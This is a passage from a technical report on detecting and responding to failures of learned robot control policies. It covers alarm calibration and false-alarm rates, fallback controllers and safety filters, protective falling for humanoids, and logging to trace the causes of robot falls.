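The monitor also predicts only a short way ahead. With π0, it predicts the result of the next ten control steps, which last 0.2 seconds at 50 steps a second. Extending this to 20 or 30 steps didn't help. A wheeled robot moving at one metre per second and braking at two metres per second squared needs half a second to stop, so if the monitor only predicted the moment the robot rolls over an edge, the warning would come too late. The monitor would have to recognise the approach to the edge as risky.

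### How the results compare

The table gives the counts for three of the monitors.

| Monitor | Robot and task | Runs | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Physical robot pushing a chair | 20 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds into the run |
| Progress probe | Simulated arm, six tasks | 600 | 64% | 5% | 60% of the way through the run |
| ReAP with OpenVLA | Simulated arm, ten tasks | 150 | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 8% of a run before the failure began |
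| ReAP with π0 | Simulated arm, ten tasks | 150 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 | 4.5% of a run before the failure began |

The rows don't show which monitor is best, because the robots, policies and thresholds differed. ReAP's false alarm rate fell from 28 per cent to 3 per cent when the policy changed. Each of the three 2026 papers also ranked its own monitor at or near the top of its comparison, so an independent test would be better evidence than any of these rankings.

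Some of the samples are very small. By the method used earlier for clean test records, catching ten out of ten failures is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent, and one false alarm in ten runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39 per cent.

ReAP's average warning time of 8 per cent of a run is about 43 of the 535 frames in a failed run. The average covers only the failures ReAP caught, at several thresholds, and it depends on when each failure began, which is hard to define. A general-purpose video model marked that moment, and Liu and colleagues call its marks approximate. Park and colleagues also used a model to mark when failures began, and their monitor raised its alarm between 2 and 8 per cent of a run before the marked moment. Four people checked the marks and agreed with 91 per cent of them, but they saw the model's answer first, which probably made them more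 likely to agree.

An average lead time also means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would have the longest lead time. On π0, STAC gave more warning than ReAP, 7.6 per cent of a run, but it also raised an alarm in most of the successful runs.

### Setting the threshold

A team needs a threshold before it has seen many failures. Conformal calibration sets one from successful runs alone.

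Suppose the team has recorded 100 successful runs. It notes the highest score in each run and sorts the 100 numbers. For *n* runs and a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the number at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 100 runs and a target of 5 per cent, this is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the team takes the 96th smallest score.

If the next successful run is comparable to the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/101, or just under 5 per cent. The team doesn't have to assume anything about how the scores are distributed.

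The team has to set the alarm threshold using the highest score from each whole run. If it chose a threshold that 1 per cent of individual scores exceed, a run with 100 independent scores would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A robot that patrols all day has no natural runs, so the team has to divide the patrol into stretches of perhaps ten minutes and count false alarms per stretch.

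The number of runs limits how strict the target can be. A 5 per cent target needs at least 19 successful runs and a 0.1 per cent target needs 999. Agia had ten successful runs for the physical chair robot. Even if he had used the highest of their scores as the threshold, this method could have guaranteed a target no stricter than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

The 5 per cent false alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of 100 runs the team might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between 2 and 9 per cent.

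Hide-and-Seek and ReAP vary the threshold during the run, because scores may normally rise at certain moments, such as during a grasp. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs plus a multiple of the scores' spread. Liu and colleagues note that their version has no strict guarantee for a limited number of runs. Combining two detectors, as ReAP does, also produces more false alarms than using one. If each has a false alarm rate of at most 15 per cent, the combined rate can reach 30 per cent. On OpenVLA, with a 15 per cent target for each, it was 28 per cent.

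Calibration does not limit how many failures a monitor misses. A monitor that produced random numbers could be calibrated to the same 5 per cent false alarm rate, and it would catch only about 5 per cent of failures. To limit missed failures, a team would need a set of failed runs comparable to future ones. With 100 such runs, it could take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the fifth smallest of these. The monitor would then miss about 5 per cent of new failures. But failures of a good robot are rare and may have little in common. A single threshold can also keep both false alarms and missed failures to about 5 per cent only if the scores of failed and successful runs hardly overlap.

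The guarantee also may not hold when conditions change. New lighting, an updated policy or a worn gripper can shift every score. When Park and colleagues applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, they acknowledged that the assumption of comparable runs held only approximately. A team should recalibrate after every software update and keep counting false alarms in operation. If 12 per cent of successful runs set off an alarm when the target is 5 per cent, something has probably changed. A fall in the false alarm rate also matters, because it may mean that scores have dropped and failures have become harder to detect.

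### Why most alarms would be false

Even a monitor that meets its target can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of failures with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 runs fail, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 of them.
- 99,900 runs succeed, and the monitor raises an alarm in 4,995 of them.

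Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or 1.9 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of runs fail, the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, the share of real alarms is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The published tests don't show this problem, because a large share of their runs fail. In ReAP's test on OpenVLA, half the runs failed and 62 of the 83 alarms (75 per cent) were real. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the monitor kept the same detection and false alarm rates, 0.3 per cent of the alarms would be real. With the much better rates on π0, 2.5 per cent of the alarms would be real.

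For the fleet of 1,000 robots doing 50,000 tasks a day, a 5 per cent false alarm rate means about 2,500 false alarms daily. Checking each one for two minutes would take more than 80 hours of work a day. People who see 50 false alarms for every real one are also likely to start ignoring the alarms.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. The team would need roughly 1,000 successful runs to calibrate a threshold for that rate, and the monitor would miss more failures at the higher threshold. At the current false alarm rate, catching every failure would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.9 to 2.0 per cent.

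Another option is to raise an alarm only when two monitors agree. This prevents fewer false alarms than it would if their errors were independent, because monitors tend to go wrong on the same runs. With independent errors, two monitors that each have a 5 per cent false alarm rate would both raise a false alarm in only 0.25 per cent of successful runs. On OpenVLA, ReAP's two halves raised false alarms in 13 and 14 of 75 successful runs. These coincided in six runs, compared with about two expected from independent errors. Requiring both halves to agree also reduced the number of failures caught from 62 to 41.

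An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having. In the example, the alarm raises the probability of failure from 0.1 per cent to 1.9 per cent. If every failure wrecked the robot, then under the rule for the flooded road, the robot should stop at every alarm if a wreck would be more than about 54 times as bad as a stop. A pause of a few seconds could easily meet that condition, but sending a technician might not.

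### Failed tasks and damaged robots

However, most failures don't wreck the robot, and none of the four studies measured damage. They counted a run as failed if the robot didn't complete the task. That measure is sensible for a company that needs the task done, but it doesn't identify self-destructive decisions.

| What happened | Label in these studies | What a damage monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
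| Task completed, robot unharmed | Success | Stay silent |
| Task completed, robot damaged | Success | Raise an alarm |
| Task not completed, robot unharmed | Failure | Stay silent |
| Task not completed, robot damaged | Failure | Raise an alarm |

The labels in the second and third rows are wrong for a damage monitor. An arm that leaves a cube on the table has failed but is unharmed, so an alarm would be false. A robot that overloads its knee but still finishes the task is labeled a success. Almost all runs of the getting-up policy trained with animation rewards would have been labeled successful, even though the policy strained the simulated humanoid's motors.

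Mislabelled successes also distort the monitor, which learns from them that violent movements are normal. Calibration then sets the threshold so that about 95 per cent of such runs pass without an alarm. If all of a robot's successful runs wear out its shoulder, the guarantee applies to those runs, and the monitor will rarely raise an alarm about the wear.

The detection rates for failed tasks therefore can't be assumed to apply to damage. Suppose ten runs in 100,000 damage the robot, and it still completes the task in five of them. A monitor that raises an alarm in 95 per cent of failed tasks and 5 per cent of completed ones would be expected to detect about five of the ten damaging runs, and in nearly all of those the task would also have failed.

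The lead times don't carry over either, because they measure the time until the task went wrong, and damage can come earlier or later. A gripper may hit the table well before the task becomes impossible, or the robot may lose its grip on a plate and damage itself only when it lunges for the plate.

These methods could be trained on damage instead of task failure. ReAP needs only one label per run, so an engineer could replace "task failed" with "torque, landing speed or contact force exceeded its limit". The runs could come from a simulator with a damage model, and the searches used before release could find the rare harmful ones. Calibration would then use runs in which the robot was not damaged, including those in which it did not finish the task. Motor monitors are better suited to detecting heat and wear.

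Damage is also rarer than task failure, so an even smaller share of alarms would be real. If one run in 10,000 damages the robot, a monitor with 95 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms would produce about 9.5 real alarms and 5,000 false ones in 100,000 runs. A monitor for damage therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate than these studies used. Park and colleagues averaged their main results over target false alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25 per cent.

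None of the studies tested walking robots, which have less time to react than an arm and often lack the overlapping plans that STAC needs. A much simpler score might detect the kind of thrashing seen in DeREK by comparing the size of the policy's corrections with their size a second earlier. A shove also causes large corrections, but they shrink as the robot recovers, so the monitor could wait for several increases in a row before raising an alarm. The threshold could come from the same calibration, using runs in which people push the robot and it stays up. At the growth rate in the earlier example, the robot's deviation from normal doubles in 14 commands, or 0.28 seconds. An alarm at that point would leave about 0.7 seconds before the deviation reached 11 times its original size.

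## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

A wheeled robot standing in a corridor can respond to almost any alarm by cutting its motors, because it then stays where it is. A running humanoid falls if its legs lose power, as GMO's overheated robot did, so a badly chosen response can cause the damage the alarm was supposed to prevent.

"Stopping" a legged robot can also mean several different commands. In terms of the joint formula, where *a* sets the stiffness and *b* the damping, the robot can:

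- cut the torque by setting *a* and *b* to zero, so that its limbs go limp;
- switch to damping by setting only *a* to zero, so that the joints resist movement and the robot sinks to the floor;
- hold a fixed pose by keeping *a* and *b* and freezing the target angles, so that it topples like a statue if it is off balance;
- come to a controlled halt by continuing to balance while it slows down.

Only the controlled halt keeps a running robot upright, and it needs a working balance controller. If the alarm is about that controller, the robot needs a second balance controller to carry out the halt.

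### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them drives the machine. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is:

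- if the policy's command would lead to a safe state at the next step, send it to the motors unchanged;
- otherwise, send the fallback controller's command.

A state is safe only if the fallback controller can keep the machine out of trouble from there onwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no driver could save. For a fallback controller that has to bring the robot back to balance, engineers call the set of states from which it succeeds its region of attraction. The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the robot is still inside that region, because the controller can't be relied on outside it.

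Hobbs and colleagues open with a rescue in which the unreliable controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Software that monitored the risk of a ground collision then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The software only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and that a pull-up would still work, whatever the reason for the dive.

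The same independence is useful with learned policies because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller. If they retrain the walking policy, they have to restart its record of clean test runs, but the evidence about the fallback controller remains valid. The fallback controller only has to keep the robot intact, not deliver the parcel, so it can also be much less capable than the policy, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses.

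How simple the safe controller can be depends on the robot. According to Nesti and colleagues, it often just halts the machine. They tested the architecture on a wheeled rover and a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. For the rover, the monitor could use limits on speed and distance to obstacles. The pendulum cannot halt safely, so its safe controller had to keep it upright, and the researchers calculated a region of attraction, a set of states from which the controller could do so. A biped is much more like the pendulum. Without a stability proof for a full humanoid, engineers will usually have to estimate its region of attraction from tests.

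That estimate determines how far the policy can go before the monitor intervenes. If the estimated region is too large, the monitor intervenes too late for the fallback controller to save the robot. If it is too small, the monitor keeps interrupting a policy that was working. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to enlarge the region for mobile robots by using several fallback controllers and choosing among them according to the situation.

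The fallback controller also shouldn't share the fault that set off the alarm. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that simple duplication leaves a system open to faults that affect both copies, and that such faults are common in learned components. Two copies of one walking policy would both thrash in the air. Even a different fallback controller will fail if it uses the same wrong state estimate. Hitomi's safe mode shows that a fallback controller can be worse than none.

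After a successful rescue, the monitor must decide when to return control to the policy. If it does so as soon as the state looks safe, the policy may repeat its mistake, and control can pass back and forth several times a second. Nesti and colleagues suggest using separate thresholds for taking and returning control, as in GMO's speed limiter, or gradually blending the two sets of commands. Neither method guarantees that the robot makes progress. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) describes a supervisor that records how far each learned action set the robot back. The policy can resume only after the robot has made up this loss and met other conditions. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the switching ends and the robot reaches its goal. It also reports 24 trials with a six-tonne robot on asphalt and soft ground.

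### Altering a command only near a limit

A safety filter is less drastic than a full handover. It leaves the policy in charge and changes a command only if the command would take the robot too close to a limit, and then by as little as possible. To build one, an engineer needs a number *h* that measures the remaining safety margin and is negative when it is too late. For a robot approaching a wall or a drop at speed *v*, with a maximum deceleration of *B*, a suitable margin is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop:

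*h* = distance − *v*²/(2*B*)

The filter then accepts a command only if it satisfies the barrier condition

*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − β) × *h*(now)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The margin may shrink by at most the share β at each step, so after *n* steps it is at least (1 − β)ⁿ times its starting value. If it starts positive, it never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter sends the one closest to what the policy wanted.

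Suppose a wheeled robot rolls towards a staircase at 1 metre per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and receives 20 commands a second. It needs 0.25 metres to stop and covers 0.05 metres per step. With β at 0.1, the filter starts to slow the robot gradually when *h* falls to 0.5, which happens 0.75 metres from the edge. The Simplex rule would let the policy drive until the robot is about 0.3 metres from the edge and then brake as hard as possible. A filter with β at 1 would also start braking at about 0.3 metres, so a smaller β makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

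Engineers disagree somewhat about how smoothly safety filters change a robot's commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe barrier methods as making smooth changes, while Jäger and colleagues list chattering, a rapid switching between altered and unaltered commands, as a drawback of safety filters. Chattering could itself wear down a robot's gears, so the engineer should check the filtered commands as well as the margin.

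The same formula shows when an alarm comes too late. The winner of the Beijing 100 metres, which ran into the barrier behind the line, averaged about 11.6 metres per second. If a robot at that speed can brake at 4 metres per second squared (an assumed figure), it needs

11.6² / (2 × 4) ≈ 17 metres

If the alarm comes 10 metres before the barrier, *h* is about −7 and no command can prevent the collision. Braking still helps, because it reduces the impact speed to 7.4 metres per second, leaving the robot with about 40 per cent of its original kinetic energy. To stop in time, the robot would have needed the alarm at least 7 metres earlier. With a delay of 0.2 seconds between the alarm and the first braking command, it would have needed the alarm another 2.3 metres earlier.

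In terms of lead time, a robot that would otherwise hold its speed needs an alarm at least

*v*/(2*B*) + delay

before the impact. Without any delay, this is 1.45 seconds for the sprinter and 0.25 seconds for the robot near the staircase. The value of *B* has to be one the robot can achieve on the worst floor it will meet. If a wet track halves the deceleration, the sprinter needs nearly 34 metres, and a filter that still assumes 4 metres per second squared will calculate a comfortable margin until it is too late. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that a guarantee derived from a model doesn't hold when the machine differs significantly from the model. A runner is also harder to describe with one number than a rover, because it can brake only when a foot is on the ground and may tip forwards if it brakes too hard.

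### Recovery on legged robots

A legged robot that is losing its balance needs to do more than brake. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a dedicated recovery policy that Google researchers tried on a four-legged robot learning to walk in the real world, where a fall could break it. A "learner" policy practised the task until the robot entered a state close to falling, for instance with its body too low or tilted too far, and then the recovery policy took over. An approximate model of the robot's motion predicted what would happen next, and the learner got control back only if all the predicted states were safe.

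The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling once. In the energy-saving task, use of the recovery policy dropped from 20 per cent to almost nothing as the learner improved. Balancing on two diagonal legs was much harder. Use of the recovery policy fell only from about 82.5 to 67.5 per cent, and the robot fell four times even though the learner had practised in simulation first.

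The recovery policy was trained by reinforcement learning, so it wasn't the simple, verified controller that Simplex calls for. The researchers first set the danger zone from theory, then adjusted it on the physical robot until the recovery policy could prevent falls. Yang acknowledges that their mathematical analysis ignored uncertainty about the surroundings and that they tuned some switching settings by hand. Still, the experiment showed that a learned recovery policy can protect a real legged robot from a policy that constantly makes mistakes, as long as the task leaves enough room to recover.

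The learner also lost points whenever the recovery policy took over. Without such a penalty, a policy may learn to rely on being rescued, but the penalty, like one for falling, may lead it to hardly move.

### Learning to fall

Sometimes no controller can keep the robot upright, and the only choice left is how it lands. Most walking policies have learned nothing about landing, because each training episode ended when the robot fell.

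*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks for the Unitree G1. The first predicts whether a fall has become unavoidable. If so, the second takes over from the walking policy and controls the landing.

To train the predictor, the researchers disturbed a simulated walking robot in six ways, including foot slips, sensor errors and delays of up to 200 milliseconds, and recorded 81,920 runs. Because nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall, they labelled the first two thirds of a run as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling, and left everything in between out of training. When they labelled the last 0.2 seconds as falling, the predictor raised its alarm 0.41 seconds before impact on average and misjudged 0.06 per cent of stable states. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds gave 0.70 seconds of warning but raised the error to 0.16 per cent.

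These error rates are shares of individual moments, not of whole runs, so they are not directly comparable with the much higher rates of the monitors for robot arms. The predictor makes 3,000 judgements a minute (50 a second), so a rate of 0.06 per cent means nearly two false alarms a minute. Ordinary walking should produce far fewer, because the test data came from runs in which something had disturbed the robot. In push tests on the physical G1, the predictor raised no false alarms. Even so, a team would need the rate per hour of normal work, since each false alarm makes a healthy robot throw itself to the floor. Requiring five alarms in a row would filter out brief errors and use only 0.08 of the 0.41 seconds.

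Unlike an ordinary fall penalty, the reward for the landing policy depends on how hard the robot lands. It deducts points for three kinds of load:

- contact forces on each part of the body beyond the part's own weight;
- forces inside the joints, measured against each joint's mechanical limit;
- torques from the impact that exceed a motor's rating.

The contact penalty depends on which part of the robot's body takes the force. A force on the head or hands counts 1,000 times as much as the same force on a shin or shoulder, and a force on the torso, thighs or elbows counts half as much. Training runs lasted only 40 steps, so the penalty for a hard landing came soon after the movements that caused it.

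The researchers then simulated more than 5,000 falls. These are the average peak loads for four responses:

| Response | Contact force (N) | Joint torque (N·m) | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the walking policy | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Hold a fixed pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

Compared with damping, which needs no training, SafeFall reduced contact force by about 59 per cent and joint torque by about 57 per cent. Meng and colleagues emphasise larger reductions of 68.3 and 78.4 per cent, but these compare SafeFall with a robot that keeps trying to walk until it hits the floor. A team without SafeFall could at least switch to damping. SafeFall's results varied widely from fall to fall, so some landings were still hard.

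On the physical robot, the researchers measured the peak impulse (force multiplied by time) over a tenth of a second. It was 286 newton-seconds with SafeFall, 22 per cent lower than the 367 with damping. This reduction isn't comparable to the 59 per cent reduction in force in simulation, because impulse can change little while peak force drops a lot. A falling robot has to lose its momentum however it lands, and a good landing mainly spreads the loss over more time and more of the body. The hardware test supports the claim that SafeFall softens falls, but it doesn't confirm the simulated figure, and the researchers didn't compare repair costs or broken parts.

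SafeFall works only on flat or nearly flat ground. The researchers had the robot misstep off a 30-centimetre platform, but they say the policy can't handle the different kinds of falls that happen on stairs and ledges, which often cause the worst damage. The predictor also has to be retrained for a walking policy with a different gait. When the researchers tried the landing policy with such a walking policy, it still halved the contact force compared with damping.

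### Cutting the torque

The emergency stop on many machines removes power. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) tested what this does to a falling humanoid. They simulated a G1 that was pushed while standing or walking, or that lost power in one leg joint, in 162 configurations with around 100 runs each. They measured the contact forces, the energy of the moving parts, and how hard the joints struck their end stops.

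Cutting all torque did worst on all three measures. Continuing the ordinary standing and walking policy wasn't much better, and it did worse than holding a fixed pose on contact force and end-stop impacts. A policy that isn't trained to fall can evidently make a fall more damaging by resisting it. The learned falling policy had the lowest contact forces and the least energy, though the joints hit their end stops slightly harder than when the robot held a fixed pose. Under the falling policy, the robot spread its legs to lower its body and propped itself on its bent arms, which formed a triangle with the ground.

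The researchers first rewarded the robot directly for bracing with its arms. It learned to push them out straight against the floor, which would probably have broken the joints of a physical robot. The final reward penalised damage instead of rewarding a particular movement.

The robots in the two studies protect different parts. In the triangle posture, the wrists take more force so that the head, torso and pelvis take less. SafeFall's robot turns its hands away from the floor and lands on its elbows, because the reward treats hands as fragile and expensive. Neither choice is right for every robot. A G1 can land on its hands if they are plain stumps, but not if they have jointed fingers, so the engineer should set the weight for each part from its price and repair time.

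Shi, Lyu and Wang also demonstrated their policy on a physical G1, which braced itself as it had in simulation. But somebody switched to the falling policy at the moment of the push, so the demonstration doesn't show that the robot could have detected the fall on its own. Shi, Lyu and Wang give no measurements of the impact.

### How sure the monitor has to be

A robot that falls on purpose gives up any chance of recovering. If an unprotected fall does damage *U*, a protected one does damage *F*, and the robot will otherwise fall with probability *p*, falling on purpose is the better choice only when

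*p* × *U* > *F*, or *p* > *F*/*U*

If damage were proportional to the peak contact force in the SafeFall simulations, *F*/*U* would be 1,279/4,036, or about 32 per cent. The true figure could be quite different, since damage often starts only above some threshold. But a monitor whose alarms are correct only 1.9 per cent of the time, as in the earlier fleet example, should never trigger a deliberate fall. It could reasonably trigger a slower walk, which delays the robot by a few seconds if the alarm is false.

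The robot can respond in stages. A weak alarm slows it down, which gives it more time to brake and reduces the energy of any fall. If the score keeps rising, the robot stops and hands over to the fallback controller. It stops trying to balance only when the fall predictor indicates that a fall is nearly certain. If a danger develops too fast for these stages, the robot has to go straight to the strongest response.

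### A collapse in Taipei and a robot that wouldn't stop

Two incidents in 2026 began, according to reports, with a communication failure and ended very differently.

At the Computex trade show in Taipei, a humanoid robot collapsed next to a Qualcomm executive who was presenting the company's robotics chip. Staff covered it with a sheet and carried it off. TechSpot identified it as a 4NE1 from Neura Robotics, and Qualcomm told TechRadar (2026) that the robot ran on Qualcomm's chip but wasn't a Qualcomm product. John's *This video of an AI robot collapsing mid-presentation gets funnier* reproduces a statement in which Qualcomm said that a brief communication glitch had triggered a fault and then a controlled shutdown. According to the statement, the robot had performed a designed "safe-collapse", "lowering itself to its knees to protect the environment around it".

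The news reports don't match that description or each other. TechSpot reported that the robot folded over backwards, and Asianet Newsable reported that it crashed face-first, so none of the three accounts is a reliable guide to how it fell. If Neura had planned a collapse and accepted the damage it might do, the fall doesn't count as a self-destructive decision. It might count as one if the robot was supposed to kneel but instead fell and broke something. None of these outlets reported whether the robot was damaged.

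The collapse may not have been necessary either. If the robot had lost only its link to an operator, it could have kept its balance, crouched and then switched off its motors close to the floor. If the link between its computer and its motors had failed, it could not have kept its balance, and having the motors switch themselves to damping would have been about the best response left.

Engineers had the opposite problem with the robot that thrashed on its back at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, because they struggled to shut it down. Cutting power to a robot in that position is safe because it can't fall any further. It was also safe for DeREK on its crane, as long as the rope held. NDTV quoted viewers asking why nobody could press a button to switch the Beijing robot off, but neither NDTV nor Pulse Nigeria gave a reason in their reports.

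A robot that has lost its communication link can't receive a stop command over it, so the robot has to start the response itself. An onboard timer can start the fallback controller if no message arrives for, say, half a second. The robot also needs a stop switch that works without its main computer. On a biped, a switch that triggers damping is usually better than one that cuts the torque, but staff still need a way to remove all power once the robot is down.

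Nobody has shown that a learned policy made the decision in either case. Qualcomm's statement suggests that somebody designed the sequence in advance, and the reports from Beijing do not establish what caused the thrashing.

### Matching the response to the alarm

An engineer can list the responses in a table before the robot starts work. The lead times below come from the tests and worked examples in this section and the previous two, so a team would have to replace them with measurements from its own robot.

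| Alarm | Typical lead time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A motor will overheat if the robot carries on | Often many minutes | Reduce speed or load, change posture, or end the job early |
| A motor is close to its cutoff temperature | About 3 seconds in a sprint, about 70 in a slow run | Slow down at once; stop and crouch before the motors cut out |
| A joint seems weaker than before | None, as the damage has begun | Finish gently if the joint still carries the load; inspect it before the next job |
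| An arm's plans contradict each other or its progress stalls | Varies; the alarm may follow the mistake | Hold still if nothing is in the way, and ask a slower model or a person |
| A wall or drop lies ahead | Must exceed *v*/(2*B*) plus any delay | Let the safety filter limit the speed; otherwise brake fully |
| A standing robot's corrections keep growing | Perhaps 0.7 seconds | Hand over to a recovery controller while it can still succeed |
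| A fall is unavoidable | About 0.4 seconds | Start the protective fall, or damping if the robot has no falling policy |
| The remote link is lost, but balance is normal | No damage is imminent | Stop walking, keep balancing, crouch, then switch off |
| The robot is thrashing on the floor | None | Cut all motor power |

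## Recording decisions and finding the cause afterwards

Once the robot has stopped, somebody has to find out what went wrong, or the failure may happen again. How much they can learn depends mostly on what the robot recorded before and during the failure.

### The semifinal fall in Beijing

GMO's Unitree G1 came tenth in the first round of the 400 metres and qualified for the semifinal. Inami and colleagues report that lane detection looked abnormal when they started the system before the semifinal, but they had no time to correct it. The robot ran diagonally to the right across its lane and fell about five seconds after the start. The team couldn't identify the cause because a technical problem had kept the robot from recording a log.

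Their only explanation, which they call unverified, is that a fall during practice that morning had bent the camera mount. A camera that points too far down moves the vanishing point, where the lane lines seem to meet, away from its position in the training images.

The robot also completed the 1,500 metres that day, without any correction for camera tilt. The paper doesn't give the order of events, but if that race came after the practice fall, the bent mount is a less likely explanation, unless somebody straightened it in between. The team added a tilt correction before the 100 metres two days later, and the robot finished, but one straight race with a different running policy is only weak evidence for that explanation.

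Other explanations fit the same facts. Shortly after the start, the path-tracking software selects the nearest lane line to the right of the camera and steers by it. If it had missed that line and selected the next one, it would have steered the robot one lane to the right. The practice fall could also have damaged a leg. A lane error alone explains only why the robot veered, because a robot that drifts into the next lane can keep running.

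The team has logs from three other races, in which the detector found at least four lane lines in every frame. These logs show what normal detection looks like, but there is no semifinal log to compare with them.

### What to record

An investigator needs enough data to trace the decision from the sensors to the motors and find where something first went wrong.

| Record | What it helps to identify |
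|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, including camera images | A broken, blocked or displaced sensor |
| State estimate | Software that misread correct sensor data |
| Inputs and outputs of the planner and the policy | The part that first issued a harmful command |
| Versions of the software, settings and map | An unintended or malicious change |
| Commands received by each motor, with its angle, torque and temperature | A broken part or a faulty connection |
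| Alarms, monitor scores and handovers | Damage done by the fallback controller |
| Operator commands, their source and the state of the link | Human error, a lost link or an intruder |

With these records, GMO's team could probably have found the cause in an afternoon. If the camera was tilted further than in the first round, the likely cause was the mount. If the tilt was normal but the path was one lane too far to the right, the likely cause was the choice of line. If the path and speed command were normal but the joint targets were not, the likely cause was the running policy. If the joint targets were normal but one joint lagged, the likely cause was a damaged leg.

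All the records need the same clock. If the motor log runs even 20 milliseconds late, a fast-moving joint appears to lag behind its target, and a healthy motor looks weak. Misaligned clocks can also reverse the apparent order of an alarm and a fall. The G1 ran its vision and its running policy on two computers, so a team would have to synchronise them. A simple check is to knock the robot before each run and see whether the spike in every motion sensor lines up with the jolt in the video. Inami and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in the 100 metres, where they couldn't tell how much time the speed limiter had added because their logs didn't line up with the official timing.

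Storage is manageable except for the images. Recording four numbers for each of the G1's 29 joints 1,000 times a second, at four bytes per number, takes about 1.7 gigabytes an hour. The team's camera took 15 colour images a second at 1,280 by 720 pixels, which is about 149 gigabytes an hour uncompressed. Compression reduces this a great deal but alters the images slightly, and the network may respond differently to them. One compromise is to keep compressed video of the whole run and hold the original images from the last minute, about 2.5 gigabytes. The robot saves those images permanently after an alarm or a fall. Tracing slow damage requires a longer record, but hourly totals of torque and temperature for each joint take up almost no space.

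The start-up program should also block a run until it confirms that the log is recording. A team might override the block in a race, but it would at least know that it was running without a log.

An attacker who controls the robot's main computer can also rewrite its log. Records are safer on a separate device that can add entries but not change old ones. Even with an intact log, investigators can't always tell an attack from an accident. A camera covered by a vandal and one covered by mud may produce the same black image, so someone has to inspect the lens.

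### From the log to the cause

The investigation can then proceed in four steps.

**An engineer can replay the logged inputs through the same policy.** A policy that no longer learns is a fixed function, so the same inputs should produce the same commands. The replay has to include any memory the policy uses, such as the last five steps of readings and commands that GMO's policy takes in. If a policy picks its actions partly at random, the log must include the random numbers. Small differences can arise when the replay runs on a different processor, so the engineer should first replay a stretch in which nothing went wrong.

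If the replay reproduces the harmful command, the policy issued it. If the replayed command differs from the recorded one, the log is incomplete, the software version is wrong, or something changed the command after the policy issued it. If the recorded commands were harmless and the robot still thrashed, the fault is in the motors or their circuits.

An engineer can find which input caused a command by changing one input at a time and running the policy again. In the earlier example, a robot leans back until it falls while its tilt reading is stuck. If the camera images suggest that the robot was upright, the engineer changes the tilt to zero and leaves the other inputs as they were. If the policy no longer gives the command to lean back, the tilt reading caused it. Readings that depend on each other, such as tilt and the rate of tilting, have to change together, because a contradictory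 pair would itself be an unfamiliar input.

This works for only a few commands at a time, because a different command would have made the robot move differently, and the rest of the recorded inputs would no longer apply.

Single swaps can also mislead when there are two faults. Correcting either Hitomi's stuck estimate or its thruster table would have saved the spacecraft, so an investigator who stopped at the first successful swap would have missed the other fault. If two sensors freeze and either one is enough to topple the robot, it still falls when only one is corrected, and an investigator using single swaps would wrongly rule out both. With ten groups of inputs there are only 45 pairs, so it makes sense to try them all.

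Engineers can look for the cause of a failure by trying to reproduce it in simulation. Before the games, Inami and colleagues built a simulated copy of the Beijing track and ran the robot's software on computer-generated camera images, from lane detection to the running policy. They could tilt the simulated camera down one degree at a time and see whether the robot veered to the right and fell. The paper doesn't report such a test.

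A successful reproduction would show that a bent mount could have caused the fall, not that it did. The team would have to simulate the rival explanations too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tilted camera leads to a fall on the right within five seconds in 60 of 100 runs and a missed lane line does so in 20 of 100. Then

odds after the test = odds before the test × 60/20

If the team had initially thought a missed line three times as likely as a bent mount, the two would now be equally likely. JAXA's inquiry into Hitomi is a good model because it separated what telemetry had confirmed from what only the simulation supported.

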